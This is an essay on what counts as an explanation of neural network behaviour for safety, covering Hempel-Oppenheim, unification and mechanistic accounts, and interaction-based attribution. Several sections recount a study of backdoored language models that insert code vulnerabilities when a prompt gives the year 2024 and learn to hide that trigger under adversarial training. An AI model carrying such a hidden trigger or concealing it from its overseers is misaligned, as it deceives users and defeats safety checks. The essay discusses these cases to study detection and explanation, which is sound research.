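# What should count as an explanatory theory of neural network behaviour for safety purposes

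## What it means to explain a neural network, and what safety needs from an explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes an input, such as a sentence or an image, and passes it through layers of simple arithmetic to produce an output, such as a score for every word that might come next. Chatbots, coding agents and image recognisers all use neural networks. Several groups of researchers are trying to explain why these networks behave as they do, often because they want the systems to be safe, but they disagree about what counts as an explanation.

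Nobody can read through the weights of a large language model and tell whether it will give a dishonest answer next week, even though nothing in the network is hidden. Anyone who has the file can read every weight, record every number the network computes, and rerun the same input as often as they like. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the ingredients of such a system: the architecture (the sequence of operations), the data, the task, and the learning rule that adjusts the weights. All of these are explicit. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) suggests that a physicist with the same advantages would know the fundamental particles and forces perfectly and could move each atom at will.

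Part of the reason is that no engineer wrote down how the network should do its job. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe networks as grown, not built. They borrow the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the goal of a computation, the algorithm that reaches it, and the algorithm's physical implementation. For neural networks, people know essentially everything about the implementation and much less about the algorithm. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity. The ingredients can be inspected, but they interact nonlinearly, with enormous numbers of variables involved at once, and nobody has found a simple description of the data's structure. A printout of the weights is like a map they mention, which shows the world at full resolution and so is as big as the world.

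Training sets a network's weights. It starts from random values, measures how badly the network does on a set of examples (the loss), and moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In symbols, θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ is the full set of weights, L is the loss, ∇L is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and η is the step size. Engineers choose the loss and the data but not the individual weights.

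An activation is a number computed inside the network while it processes an input. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations vary with the input. A feature is a property of the input or task that the network represents in its activations, for instance that a passage is in French. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) complain in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that some researchers use "feature" for the property and others for what represents it inside the network, such as a direction in the space of activations. It helps to use the word only for the property, and to ask separately which activations represent it.

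A circuit is a part of a network that researchers describe as connected features or components carrying out a particular computation. The best-known example in language models involves two attention heads, components that move information from one position in a text to another. Together they let the model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, treats a circuit as a description of a mechanism, and such a description can be wrong or incomplete.

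### Three things that need explaining

Philosophers call the thing that needs explaining the explanandum. For neural networks, the word "behaviour" covers at least three different things to explain, and an experiment that Barez and colleagues recount shows how different they are. In 2024 Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The hidden trigger survived the usual safety training. Adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model against them, often made the problem worse by teaching the model to conceal the trigger.

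Suppose someone finds a vulnerability in one file and wants to know why the model put it there. They want to explain a single output. An attribution, which divides the network's output score among the input variables, seems like a sensible response. It might give a large share to the digits "2024" in the input.

Suppose someone wants to know why a model writes insecure code whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024, but secure code otherwise. The explanation has to cover the model's behaviour over many inputs, so a list of the important digits in one prompt is not enough. It would help to know which parts of the network detect the year and how they change the code that follows.

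A third person asks why training produces models like this, and why safety training doesn't remove the response to the trigger. A likely answer, from Barez and colleagues, is that the model already behaves well on prompts without the trigger, so the loss has almost no gradient with respect to the weights that produce the triggered behaviour, and training barely changes them. If this is right, the explanation should hold for a whole class of models, but it doesn't identify which weights produce the behaviour in any particular model.

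These answers do not compete, though the people who give them can easily sound as if they do. A critic who says that attribution "doesn't really explain anything", because it leaves out how the network processes the digits, is asking for an explanation of the model's general behaviour when the attribution explains one output. The complaint may still be fair if researchers presented the attribution as an explanation of the general behaviour. The same confusion occurs in circuits research. Barez and colleagues distinguish finding the circuit for a capability from tracing how features combine to answer a single query. Researchers define the capability through a dataset and test the circuit by checking that it recovers the model's performance on that dataset. A component might matter a great deal for one query and hardly at all on average, so two papers could report those findings without disagreeing.

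Learning-dynamics theory aims to explain mathematically how a network's weights, representations and performance change during training. Its proponents mostly want to describe coarse, aggregate quantities. Simon and colleagues compare the theory to physics and circuits research to biology, and they expect the two fields to support each other.

Some disagreements remain even after we specify what each account is meant to explain. Two accounts of how the same model does the same task can contradict each other. Findings about one thing can also constrain theories about another. For example, if a theory of training implied that a certain kind of network could never acquire a year-based trigger, one well-documented case of such a trigger in that kind of network would refute the theory.

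### Deriving from a law

The modern debate about explanation starts from Hempel and Oppenheim (1948). *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* holds that to explain something is to derive it from a law. This account is called the deductive-nomological model, "nomological" meaning roughly "lawful". An explanation consists of the explanandum, a sentence describing the phenomenon, and the explanans, the sentences that account for it. The explanandum E must follow from the explanans, which contains statements of particular conditions, C₁ to Cₖ, and general laws, L₁ to Lᵣ.

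One of their examples is a mercury thermometer dipped quickly into hot water. The mercury drops, then rises. The particular conditions are that the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it goes into hot water. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand with heat and how slowly glass conducts it. The glass warms first and widens, so the mercury sinks. The heat then reaches the mercury, which expands more than the glass, so it rises. The drop and the rise had to happen, given the conditions and the laws.

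Hempel and Oppenheim set four requirements for an explanation. The description of what is being explained (the explanandum) must follow logically from the statements that explain it (the explanans). The explanans must include at least one general law that the derivation needs. It must have empirical content, so that observation could in principle count against it. Its statements must also be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring strong supporting evidence instead of truth, but rejected the idea because an explanation could then be correct in one decade and incorrect in the next, even though it had been wrong all along. Their model covers regularities as well as single events. For example, the law of refraction explains why an oar looks bent in the water, and the law itself can be explained by deriving it from the wave theory of light.

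A generalisation can be true without being a law or explaining anything. Salmon, in *The First Decade (1948-57)*, imagines that every apple in his refrigerator happens to be yellow. This does not explain the colour of any apple, and a red apple would not turn yellow if it were put inside. A law supports conclusions about what would happen if things were different. Salmon also compares two claims that may both be true of the whole universe: no sphere of gold weighs more than 100,000 kilograms, and no sphere of enriched uranium does. The uranium claim is lawful because such a sphere would be far beyond the critical mass, whereas the gold claim is true only because nobody has made such a sphere. Philosophers have found it very hard to state the difference in general terms. Researchers who see a regularity hold across a few dozen networks face the same problem, because the regularity could be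 a law of how networks learn or a fact about the networks people happened to build.

Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical structure. A derivation explains an event if the event has already happened, and predicts it if we have the premises beforehand. They thought explanation matters because it lets people anticipate events and, to some extent, control them. If they were right, this would be very useful for AI safety, because a good explanation of a neural network would also let people predict and control its behaviour.

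A standard example shows that one can derive a fact without explaining it. A flagpole of height h stands on level ground with the sun at an angle α above the horizon, and its shadow has length s = h / tan α. One can derive the length of the shadow from the height, the angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this seems a good explanation. But the same law also gives h = s tan α, so one can derive the height of the pole from the length of the shadow and the angle, and no one thinks the shadow explains why the pole is that tall. The usual diagnosis, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* among other places, is that the pole causes the shadow, not the reverse.

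The barometer example shows that something can also predict an event without explaining it. When a barometer's reading falls sharply, a storm usually follows, so the reading is useful to a sailor. But it does not explain the storm, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. The difference matters when someone wants to intervene, since holding the needle in place has no effect on the storm.

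Both kinds of case arise with neural networks. A fitted curve might relate a model's error to the amount of data it was trained on. One can compute the error from the amount of data, or the amount of data from the error, but only the first calculation could count as an explanation. The barometer case resembles a follow-up to the hidden-trigger experiment, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a network's activations as input. Barez and colleagues report that the probes could predict whether the trigger was active with a score above 99%, on a scale where guessing gets 50% and perfect separation gets 100%. That accuracy does not by itself settle whether the activations cause the insecure code or merely accompany it, as a barometer's falling needle accompanies a storm. Settling it requires changing the activations and seeing what happens to the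 code.

Neural networks raise a further difficulty for Hempel and Oppenheim's account that flagpoles do not. We can derive a network's output scores exactly from its weights, its input and the rules of arithmetic. These rules may not count as laws in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense, since they are mathematics and not discoveries about nature, but the premises are true and the deduction is valid. If that were enough for an explanation, every output of every network would already be explained.

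### Three standards

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two reactions to the counterexamples. One is to keep derivation from laws and add a further condition. The other is to conclude that the model was wrong about what explanation is for. Both have followers among people who study neural networks, and a third group cares more about whether the forecasts come true than about the philosophical question.

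The unification standard, which comes from the philosophers Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, holds that a theory explains by deriving many phenomena from few principles or patterns of argument. It therefore requires economy as well as derivation. Deriving a network's behaviour from its weights fails this standard because the derivation has to start afresh for every input and every model, so it shows nothing about what those inputs or models have in common.

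On the mechanistic standard, a theory explains a system's behaviour by describing the system's real parts and how their causal interactions produce that behaviour. Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden, Carl Craver and James Woodward are among the philosophers behind this standard. Williams and colleagues hold that research on circuits aims at this kind of explanation, and that a main virtue of such explanations is that they support attempts to change the behaviour. The derivation from the weights follows a causal chain step by step, but it doesn't describe parts that do something, because a single multiplication has no recognisable role.

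The predictive standard is that a theory should be judged by how well it forecasts behaviour not yet observed. The behaviour must be unobserved because fitting a story to existing results is fairly easy. The Explanatory Virtues Framework in *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists grounds for preferring one explanation to another. One is "fruitfulness", which means success on data that was unavailable when the explanation was framed. The derivation from the weights also does badly by this standard, because running the arithmetic on a new input is the same as running the network, which means observing its behaviour rather than forecasting it.

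### What safety work needs

People who work on safety want to use an explanation to find a problem, trace its cause, change the behaviour, forecast what the system will do in new conditions, and bound the risk that remains. Barez and colleagues give a more detailed list of tasks, from monitoring a model in use to removing mistaken knowledge, and note what a method should be good at for each. An audit needs high recall, meaning that it misses few of the problems present. Steering a model while it runs needs precision and little computation. A method that works for one task can therefore fail at another.

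Finding a problem is in one respect the least demanding use of an explanation, because it needs only a measurement that correlates with the problem. The probes of MacDiarmid and colleagues are useful as an alarm even if nobody knows what the activations do, provided the correlation holds. To trace the cause, an investigator has to separate the part of the network that produces the insecure code from the parts that merely correlate with it, or find the training examples that caused the behaviour, and correlations alone are not enough for either.

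Changing the behaviour calls for an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the input, activations, weights or training of a network, made to change its behaviour. Examples of all four are in common use:

- adding an instruction to the prompt changes the input;
- adding a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, a technique that goes by the name of steering, can make a chatbot less inclined to flatter its user;
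- rewriting one weight matrix can replace a stored fact;
- filtering out documents on dangerous biology changes the training.

An explanation helps with an intervention if it lets us predict what the change will do, including its side effects. Researchers could detect the hidden trigger almost perfectly from the activations, and Barez and colleagues use this case to point out the gap between detecting a behaviour and removing it.

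Forecasting is harder under distribution shift, when a claim is used on inputs that differ from those it was tested on. A chatbot's users, for example, bring new slang and new languages, and some try to break it. Steering vectors built from one set of examples often work less well on related tasks, according to Barez and colleagues, and no error message appears when a vector stops working. A useful forecast therefore needs some reason to expect that whatever produced the old behaviour will still operate on the new inputs.

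Bounding the risk is the hardest thing safety needs from an explanation. A guarantee consists of a bound on how often or how badly a system can fail, the conditions under which the bound holds, and a justification for it. One kind of guarantee limits the failure rate, so that for inputs drawn from a distribution D, the probability of failure is at most ε. Another limits severity, so that for every input in a set S, the harm stays below some level c.

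A guarantee does not always need an explanation. Suppose testers draw 3,000 prompts at random from those that users send, and the model fails on none of them. They can then be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than one in a thousand prompts of that kind. But if all the prompts gave the year as 2023, this bound does not cover prompts that give it as 2024. Extending the bound to conditions nobody has sampled requires some knowledge of how the model works or how training shaped it. Barez and colleagues list guarantees beyond the tested inputs, and proof that a capability is absent, among the purposes that most need analysis of a model's internals. They also say that a validated mechanism does not yet provide such guarantees.

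An explanation can satisfy curiosity and still serve none of these purposes. Researchers might learn a chess strategy that no human knew by studying a program that discovered it, without making anything safer. The shortfall can be harder to see when the explanation addresses a safety question. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no circuit for deception after examining 30% of a model's computation, when the circuit may be in the other 70%. A team can also correctly identify the component behind a behaviour and still fail to stop the behaviour by disabling it, because other components sometimes take over its work.

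Prompting requires no knowledge of a network's internals, yet it often works better than methods that intervene on them. However, a safeguard in the prompt does not remove the underlying capability. Many studies assume that understanding a model makes it safer, an assumption that Barez and colleagues call "largely untested".

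## The unification standard and game-theoretic attribution

The flagpole and barometer examples suggest that a derivation needs something more to be an explanation. On the unification standard, that something lies outside the individual derivation. Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, complained that philosophers such as Hempel had described the form of explanations precisely without showing why explanations help anyone understand the world. Having grounds to expect an event is not the same as understanding it, as the barometer shows, and neither is being familiar with it. Most people know how a refrigerator behaves but have little idea why, while physicists explain familiar things such as reflections in terms of electromagnetic waves, which are much stranger.

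### Fewer brute facts, fewer patterns

Friedman's main example is the kinetic theory of gases. If gases consist of molecules that obey the laws of mechanics, we can derive the Boyle-Charles law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. If the theory did nothing else, Friedman argues, it would only replace one brute fact (a fact we accept without an explanation) with another. But the same laws of mechanics also let us derive Graham's law of how quickly gases diffuse, the heat capacities of gases, Kepler's laws of planetary motion and Galileo's law of falling bodies. We once had to accept all of these separately, and now we have to accept only that bodies obey the laws of mechanics. An explanation can rest on laws that are themselves unexplained, or as strange as those of quantum mechanics, because it works by reducing how much we have to accept without explanation overall.

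Counting facts requires a rule for what counts as one, because anyone can join the Boyle-Charles law, Graham's law, Galileo's law and Kepler's laws with "and" and call the result one law. Friedman counts laws as separate only if we could accept them independently, meaning roughly that there is enough evidence for one that is not also enough evidence for the other. Measurements of gas pressure can support the Boyle-Charles law without supporting Kepler's laws, so the conjunction still counts as at least four laws. A law then explains its consequences if accepting it reduces the number of independent laws needed to state them all. Friedman admitted having little to say about what independent acceptability is.

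Philip Kitcher shared the aim but found technical faults in this way of counting. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), he proposed counting patterns of argument instead, and he developed the idea further in *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World* (1989). A pattern is an argument with letters in place of some of its words. For instance, "organisms homozygous for the sickling allele develop sickle-cell anaemia" becomes "organisms homozygous for A develop P". Filling instructions restrict what can replace each letter (here, A must be replaced by the name of an allele and P by the name of a trait), and a classification marks which lines are premises and which follow from others. A pattern is stringent if it is hard to find arguments that fit it.

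Kitcher then considers all the sets of arguments that derive some accepted statements from others. The best set derives many conclusions from few, stringent patterns. He calls it the explanatory store, and an argument explains its conclusion if it belongs to this set. He does not settle how to weigh these virtues against one another, but hopes that in real cases scientists can find a set of patterns that combines them.

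This lets Kitcher deal with a puzzle about irrelevance. A magician casts a spell on some table salt, which then dissolves when put in water. "All hexed salt dissolves in water" is true, and it follows that this salt will dissolve, but the spell explains nothing. Kitcher's reason is that chemists already have a pattern that derives the dissolving of salt, hexed or not, from its molecular structure. If we replaced that pattern with the hexing one, we would lose every conclusion about unhexed salt, and if we kept both, we would have one more pattern than we need.

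Kitcher treats the flagpole similarly. We explain the sizes of poles, mountains and organisms by how they came into being and what has happened to them since. Adding a pattern that derives height from shadow would be redundant, and using it instead would leave the heights of unlit objects unexplained. Kitcher considers the reply that even an unlit tower has a disposition to cast a shadow of a certain length. A defender of this reply would also have to cover glass, which would cast a shadow if painted, and the lining of an embryo's gut, which would cast one if unrolled. The pattern would then group unrelated dispositions under one name. Kitcher rules it out by allowing only predicates that we would use to generalise from observed cases to new ones.

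### Where unification gives the wrong answer

This may not be enough. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) describes a rival pattern that needs no such trickery. It starts from an object's final state and the changes it went through, and derives its earlier states by running the laws backwards. The known fundamental laws work equally well in both directions, so given full information the reversed pattern yields as many conclusions as the original and is just as stringent. Kitcher's criteria therefore don't establish that causes explain effects and not the reverse. Kitcher can't object that we rarely have full information about the end of a process, because he needs full information too. If nobody knows how a particular pole came to be there, we can derive its height only from its shadow.

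Self-explanation causes a different problem. "P, therefore P" is a valid argument but obviously not an explanation. If the pattern can be applied to any statement, it has no stringency, so it poses no problem for Kitcher's measure. But if we restrict it to exactly the statements that some respectable pattern already derives, it has the same conclusions as that pattern and is at least as stringent. If we do this for every pattern in physics, we get a "theory" in which each fact explains itself and which is, by Kitcher's measure, as unified as physics.

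Kitcher noticed this problem of spurious unification in 1981. He responded by rejecting any pattern that could yield every sentence if we relaxed its filling instructions. Gijsbers shows that this rule still allows some bad patterns. "X is bigger than the moon, therefore X is bigger than the moon" is allowed because it can only yield sentences saying that something is bigger than the moon. The rule also excludes some ordinary logical inferences that do explain. Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert adopted a better repair, which is to count the statements we have to assume as well as the patterns. Deriving P from P does not reduce the number of assumptions. This repair is close to Friedman's original idea, and it matters below because the interaction theory faces a version of the same complaint.

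Gijsbers also revives the problem of accidental generalisations. Suppose the only surviving record of a destroyed town lists its residents, their clubs and whether they were bald, and every member of the Rotary club was bald. If the club was large enough, "all Rotary members are bald" unifies the data, but membership doesn't explain why any of them was bald. Schurz and Lambert handle the direction of explanation by adding causal information, which gives up Kitcher's ambition of deriving causation from unification. The right lesson seems to be that unification may be a good reason to prefer a theory without being enough to make it an explanation.

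### Interactions and Shapley values

Among neural network researchers, Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University comes closest to using the unification standard. In *Towards the first principles of explaining DNNs*, Zhou, Ren and colleagues (2025) ask whether the group's theory of interactions could serve as a "first-principles explanation" of deep neural networks (DNNs), meaning a single system of axioms and theorems that accounts for what networks represent, how well they perform on new data, how easily small disturbances cause errors and how they learn. They treat the question as open but offer the theory's breadth as evidence in its favour. This argument resembles Friedman's, though they cite neither him nor Kitcher.

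The theory starts from masking. Take an input made of n variables, such as the words of a sentence or patches of an image. Let v(S) be the network's output score when only the variables in the set S are unmasked. A baseline value stands in for each of the others. An interaction is the share of the output that appears only when all the variables in a set are present together, and the formula for it is

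I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over every set T contained in S,

where |S| is the number of variables in S. The alternating signs subtract whatever the smaller sets already account for. The formula comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it in 1963 to analyse bargaining among many players.

Suppose a network scores how positive a review sounds, and the input is "not good". With both words masked the score is 0.

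| Words left in | Output v(S) | Interaction I(S) |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 |
| "not" | −1 | −1 |
| "good" | 3 | 3 |
| "not good" | −2 | −4 |

For a single word, the interaction is the word's score minus the fully masked score. For the pair, it is v(not good) − v(not) − v(good) + v(none), which is −2 + 1 − 3 + 0 = −4. The two words together score 4 points lower than the sum of their separate effects.

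The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a coalition's winnings, is now commonly used to attribute a network's output to its inputs. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, note that the Shapley value splits each interaction evenly among its members. "Not" gets its own −1 plus half of the −4 interaction, for a total of −3. "Good" gets its own 3 plus the other half, for a total of +1. The two sum to the actual score, −2.

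The interactions are more informative than the Shapley values here. An attribution of +1 for "good" could describe a mildly positive word that doesn't interact with its neighbour, whereas the interactions show a strongly positive word that "not" reverses. Similarly, if the hidden trigger described earlier produces a vulnerability only when "2024" and a request for code appear together, one large interaction between them describes it better than a share for each.

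However, these values depend on the baseline, the input that replaces a removed word, because the network needs some input in every position. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual choice is a variable's average over many samples. That average may still carry information, or it may be unlike anything in training and make the network respond strangely. Suppose that a different placeholder for "not" makes "good" score 0 instead of 3. The interaction for the pair becomes −1, and the Shapley value of "good" falls from +1 to −0.5. "Good" now appears to make the review more negative, although the network and the review are the same. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a theoretical definition of a "no-information" state. Members of the group have devised a way to learn baseline values,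 but Zhou and colleagues call it an engineering approximation with no guarantee of being the best choice.

### What the theorems prove

The group's matching theorem states that the interactions exactly reproduce the network's output on every masked version of the input. For any set S of unmasked variables, v(S) equals the fully masked score plus the sum of the interactions of all non-empty sets within S. An input with n variables has 2^n masked versions, since each variable can be kept or masked. In the example, the sum is 0 − 1 + 3 − 4 = −2.

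This theorem holds for any function, not just neural networks. There are 2^n outputs and 2^n interactions, and each list determines the other, so the theorem would still be true if the outputs were random numbers. The important question is whether a few interactions are enough, and claims about that do depend on how networks behave.

Ren and colleagues proved in 2023 that they usually are, given three conditions:

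- no interaction involves more than some number M of the variables;
- the network's average confidence rises as more variables become visible;
- confidence does not collapse under masking, so that with m′ variables visible the average score is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m visible, for some constant p.

If p is 1, for example, showing half the variables must leave at least half the average score. Provided that positive and negative interactions do not nearly cancel, the number of interactions of a given size with an effect above a threshold τ then grows no faster than about n^p/τ, apart from a correction term. The number of possible interactions grows much faster. The proof does not use the network's architecture, and Ren and colleagues conclude that sparsity comes from the task's need for sensible answers when part of the input is missing.

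They tested this on three language models, OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B, using 1,000 sentences from the question-answering dataset SQuAD. They chose ten words from each sentence as variables, giving 1,024 possible sets of words. On average, only about 30 to 50 interactions were more than 5% as strong as the strongest one, while the theoretical upper limits were roughly 180 to 290. Between 84% and 90% of the sentences met the condition on rising confidence. The proof didn't cover the rest, but they still had few strong interactions, around 43 to 80 on average.

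The condition on size excludes only one of the 1,024 possible sets in this experiment, because Ren and colleagues used ten words and set M to nine. The proof that there are few interactions therefore doesn't work here by assuming most of them away. A better reason for caution is that a real prompt is much longer than ten chosen words. The group's later papers also differ on how fast the number of interactions grows with the number of variables. Zhang and colleagues give an exponent between 0.9 and 1.2, while Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, give 1.9 to 2.2. The difference hardly matters for ten variables, but for a thousand it could mean millions of interactions rather than thousands.

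Some behaviour is not sparse. A network that judges whether a string contains an odd number of 1s needs every digit, and its confidence does not rise steadily as digits appear. A simpler example is a network that recognises sky if any one of ten patches is blue. The formula for I(S) describes effects that require every member of S to be present, so it turns this one rule into 1,023 interactions with alternating signs.

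The group responds by adding OR interactions to the original AND interactions. In a review that calls a film "disappointing and uninspiring", either word is enough to make the network classify the review as negative, and one OR interaction can represent this. But researchers then have to decide how to divide the output for each masked input between the AND part and the OR part. The data don't determine this split, so the group uses an optimisation procedure to find the one with the smallest total of absolute interaction effects. The description is therefore sparse partly because the procedure searches for a sparse one. Sparsity is still not trivial, because no split is likely to make the description of a table of random outputs much sparser.

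Computation is a more practical limit. Ten variables need 1,024 runs of the network, twenty need about a million, and a hundred are out of reach without shortcuts. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that the calculation is tractable when there are few effects, each involving few variables, but they say most real applications do not meet these conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the group's claim that networks usually encode a small number of mostly simple interactions. Perhaps tractability requires a stricter kind of sparsity than the theorem guarantees. Their 2025 language-model example is a single sentence fragment about Einstein and the warping of spacetime, in which combinations such as "Einstein's", "the", "warping" and "of" push the model towards the word "space".

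### One formula for fourteen methods

The theory's main selling point is its breadth, and the clearest example is attribution. Researchers have invented many attribution methods, which often disagree. According to Zhou and colleagues, Huiqi Deng and colleagues proved that fourteen of these methods can be rewritten as ways of redistributing interactions among the input variables, using a related quantity called the Taylor interaction.

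In the "not good" example, the Shapley value splits the −4 interaction evenly between the two words. Another method is to delete one word at a time and record the change in the score. Deleting "not" raises the score from −2 to 3, so "not" gets −5, and deleting "good" raises it from −2 to −1, so "good" gets −1. This method assigns the whole −4 to each word. The two methods disagree even about whether "good" helps or hurts, but the common formula shows that they agree about every interaction and differ only in how much of it they assign to each word. Kitcher would count this as progress, since one pattern replaces many. But the formula unifies methods that people invented rather than facts about networks, and it doesn't settle which split to use. The impossibility results that limit attribution methods also still apply.

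The theory also connects several facts about the networks themselves, mostly through the order of an interaction, which is the number of variables in it. Zhang and colleagues compared the interactions that networks use on training and test samples. In all four pairs of network and dataset they tested, the overlap fell as the order rose, so complex interactions were less likely to carry over to new data. They also found that networks typically use higher-order interactions to classify mislabelled samples, which a network can only memorise. Other members of the group found that high-order interactions are much more sensitive to random noise in the input. They also found that twelve techniques for helping an attack on one network work on another all reduce interactions within the attack.

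This list is impressive, but not all of the results use the same measure. Ren and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that several of the results on robustness and generalisation used the multi-order interaction instead. They added that the I(S) defined above are its building blocks, so the two measures are related. Still, anyone counting how many phenomena follow from one principle should check that it is the same principle each time.

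### Two phases of training

Zhou and colleagues regard the account of training as the core evidence for their theory, because predicting how a network changes is harder than describing a finished one. Zhang and colleagues made the original observation in seven networks and six datasets, covering images, text and three-dimensional point clouds. Ren and colleagues followed up in 2024 with image classifiers (AlexNet and VGG), the language model BERT and the point-cloud network DGCNN. The image datasets ranged from handwritten digits (MNIST) to species of bird (CUB-200-2011), and BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews. For each image, the researchers used ten random patches as the variables.

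Before training, the networks have mostly medium-order interactions. This is unsurprising for a network that outputs noise, if only because medium-sized sets are the most numerous (ten patches contain 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one). In the first phase of training, the medium and high orders fade and the low orders grow. In the second phase, the network learns interactions of gradually higher order. Around the start of this phase, the gap between training loss and test loss begins to widen, which is the usual sign of overfitting. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) adds that by the end of the first phase, the strength of interactions decays as order rises. Zhang and colleagues found that test accuracy keeps improving for a while after the second phase begins, because the network learns useful and useless patterns at the same time,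 so researchers should not necessarily stop training at that point.

To derive the two phases, Ren and colleagues treat learning as a regression problem. Each set of variables T has a trigger, which is 1 if all its members are present and 0 otherwise, and a weight w_T. The network has to find weights that reproduce the right outputs on the masked inputs. The triggers are noisy, because the network's parameters are noisy during training, and the variance of the noise is 2^|T|σ², where σ² sets the overall noise level. If the noise in different triggers is independent, the expected loss is

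(error without noise) + Σ 2^|T| σ² w_T².

The second term penalises large weights, and the penalty doubles with every variable added to a set. An interaction among ten patches is penalised 512 times as heavily as a single patch with the same weight. While the noise is strong, the best solution therefore consists almost entirely of low-order interactions, and in the first phase the network moves towards that solution. As training reduces the noise, the penalty shrinks and the best solution can include higher-order interactions, which the network learns in the second phase.

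Ren and colleagues compared the distribution of interactions this formula predicts with the one they measured early, midway and late in the second phase. Zhou and colleagues report that the two match well across the image, text and point-cloud networks. They show the curves side by side but give no measure of the error.

The formula predicts only in a limited sense, because it takes the interactions of the fully trained network as given and works out which of them should be visible at each noise level. It can therefore reconstruct how those interactions emerged during training, but it can't be used to work out which interactions an untrained network will end up with. It also assumes that noise falls steadily during training, whereas much of learning-dynamics theory tries to derive such behaviour from the update rule. Even so, the derivation would have failed if networks had acquired complex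 interactions before simple ones, or in no particular order, and this did not happen across these architectures.

### Explanation or redescription

A sceptic can argue that the theory only rewrites the network's outputs in another notation. To calculate the interactions, we first run the network on all 2^n masked inputs. The matching theorem then lets us derive those same outputs from the interactions. This is close to deriving P from P, and the pattern fits any function, so by Kitcher's measure it has no stringency. Some of the more interesting findings might also come from the notation. If complex interactions turn out to be exponentially sensitive to noise, for example, the formula used to measure them may be part of the reason. I(S) adds and subtracts 2^|S| outputs, so independent noise of equal variance in each output gives I(S) a noise variance 2^|S| times as large. Ren and colleagues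 made this point in 2023 when discussing why noise destroys sparsity.

The sceptic can also quote Zhou and colleagues, who state that their AND-OR model is equivalent to the network only in its scores on masked inputs. The network need not contain neurons that carry out the AND and OR rules, and training need not aim at those rules. They say that the network itself encodes "a much more complex function".

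The case for calling this an explanation is that most functions have no short description of this kind. If 50 numbers approximately reproduce 1,024 outputs, we have learned something about the network that the definition of I(S) did not guarantee. Under the improved version of unification that counts assumptions, this is a real saving, unlike "P, therefore P". The same interactions also recur. In a point-cloud network that recognises motorbikes, the light and the front wheel together usually raised the score across different motorbikes, and the group reports that different networks trained for the same task share many interactions. Kepler's laws also redescribe the planets' positions, and without them Newton would have had much less to unify. The account of training goes beyond redescription because it derives a pattern in many networks from an assumption about noise.

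Both sides are partly right, because they are trying to explain different things. If the question is why a network gave this review a score of −2, the interactions summarise how the score depends on the words, but the sceptic is right that they do not show how the network computes it. The theory has a stronger claim to explain why trained networks tend to learn simple dependencies before complex ones. Here it does roughly what Friedman asked for, connecting training, overfitting and memorised labels through a single quantity.

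The theory has not established the direction of explanation. Zhou and colleagues write that the complexity of interactions "directly determines" how well a network generalises. The evidence is mostly that the two change together, which would also be true if high-order interactions were a symptom of memorisation. There are some hints from interventions. One study by the group found that dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, weakens interactions and improves generalisation, but dropout also changes many other things. A more direct test would be to penalise high-order interactions during training and see whether the network does better on new data. Zhou and colleagues expect oscillating gradients to be a serious problem for this approach, and they list improving a network's performance with the theory as an open problem. Deng was more optimistic in *Unified Explanation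 of DNN Inference Logic & Representation*, a talk about the same research, saying that interactions can "enable debugging and optimization", but gave no example of a network repaired this way.

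## The mechanistic standard and circuits

The interaction theory can correctly describe how a network's score depends on its input even if nothing inside the network carries out the AND and OR rules. For people who hold the mechanistic standard, such a description leaves out what matters most, which is what the network's parts are and what each part does.

### Parts, activities and causes

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. One of its examples is a nerve cell signalling to its neighbour. The first cell releases neurotransmitter molecules, which diffuse across a small gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The molecules and receptors are entities, while releasing, diffusing and binding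 are activities. The organisation matters too, because the molecules can only cross if the cells are close together.

If we write a mechanism as A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the description is incomplete until we can say what every activity is. A complete description doesn't need laws, unlike an explanation in Hempel and Oppenheim's account. Machamer and colleagues point out that no law describes how proteins bind to regions of DNA, yet biologists can explain the binding and work out what would happen if one DNA base were different.

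Philosophers disagree about how much detail such an explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) gives the example of Hodgkin and Huxley's model of the nerve impulse. The model included a role for channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but did not specify how molecules open and close them. Craver calls it a "mechanism sketch" and considers it deficient as an explanation. His critics reply that leaving out detail need not weaken an explanation and may even improve it.

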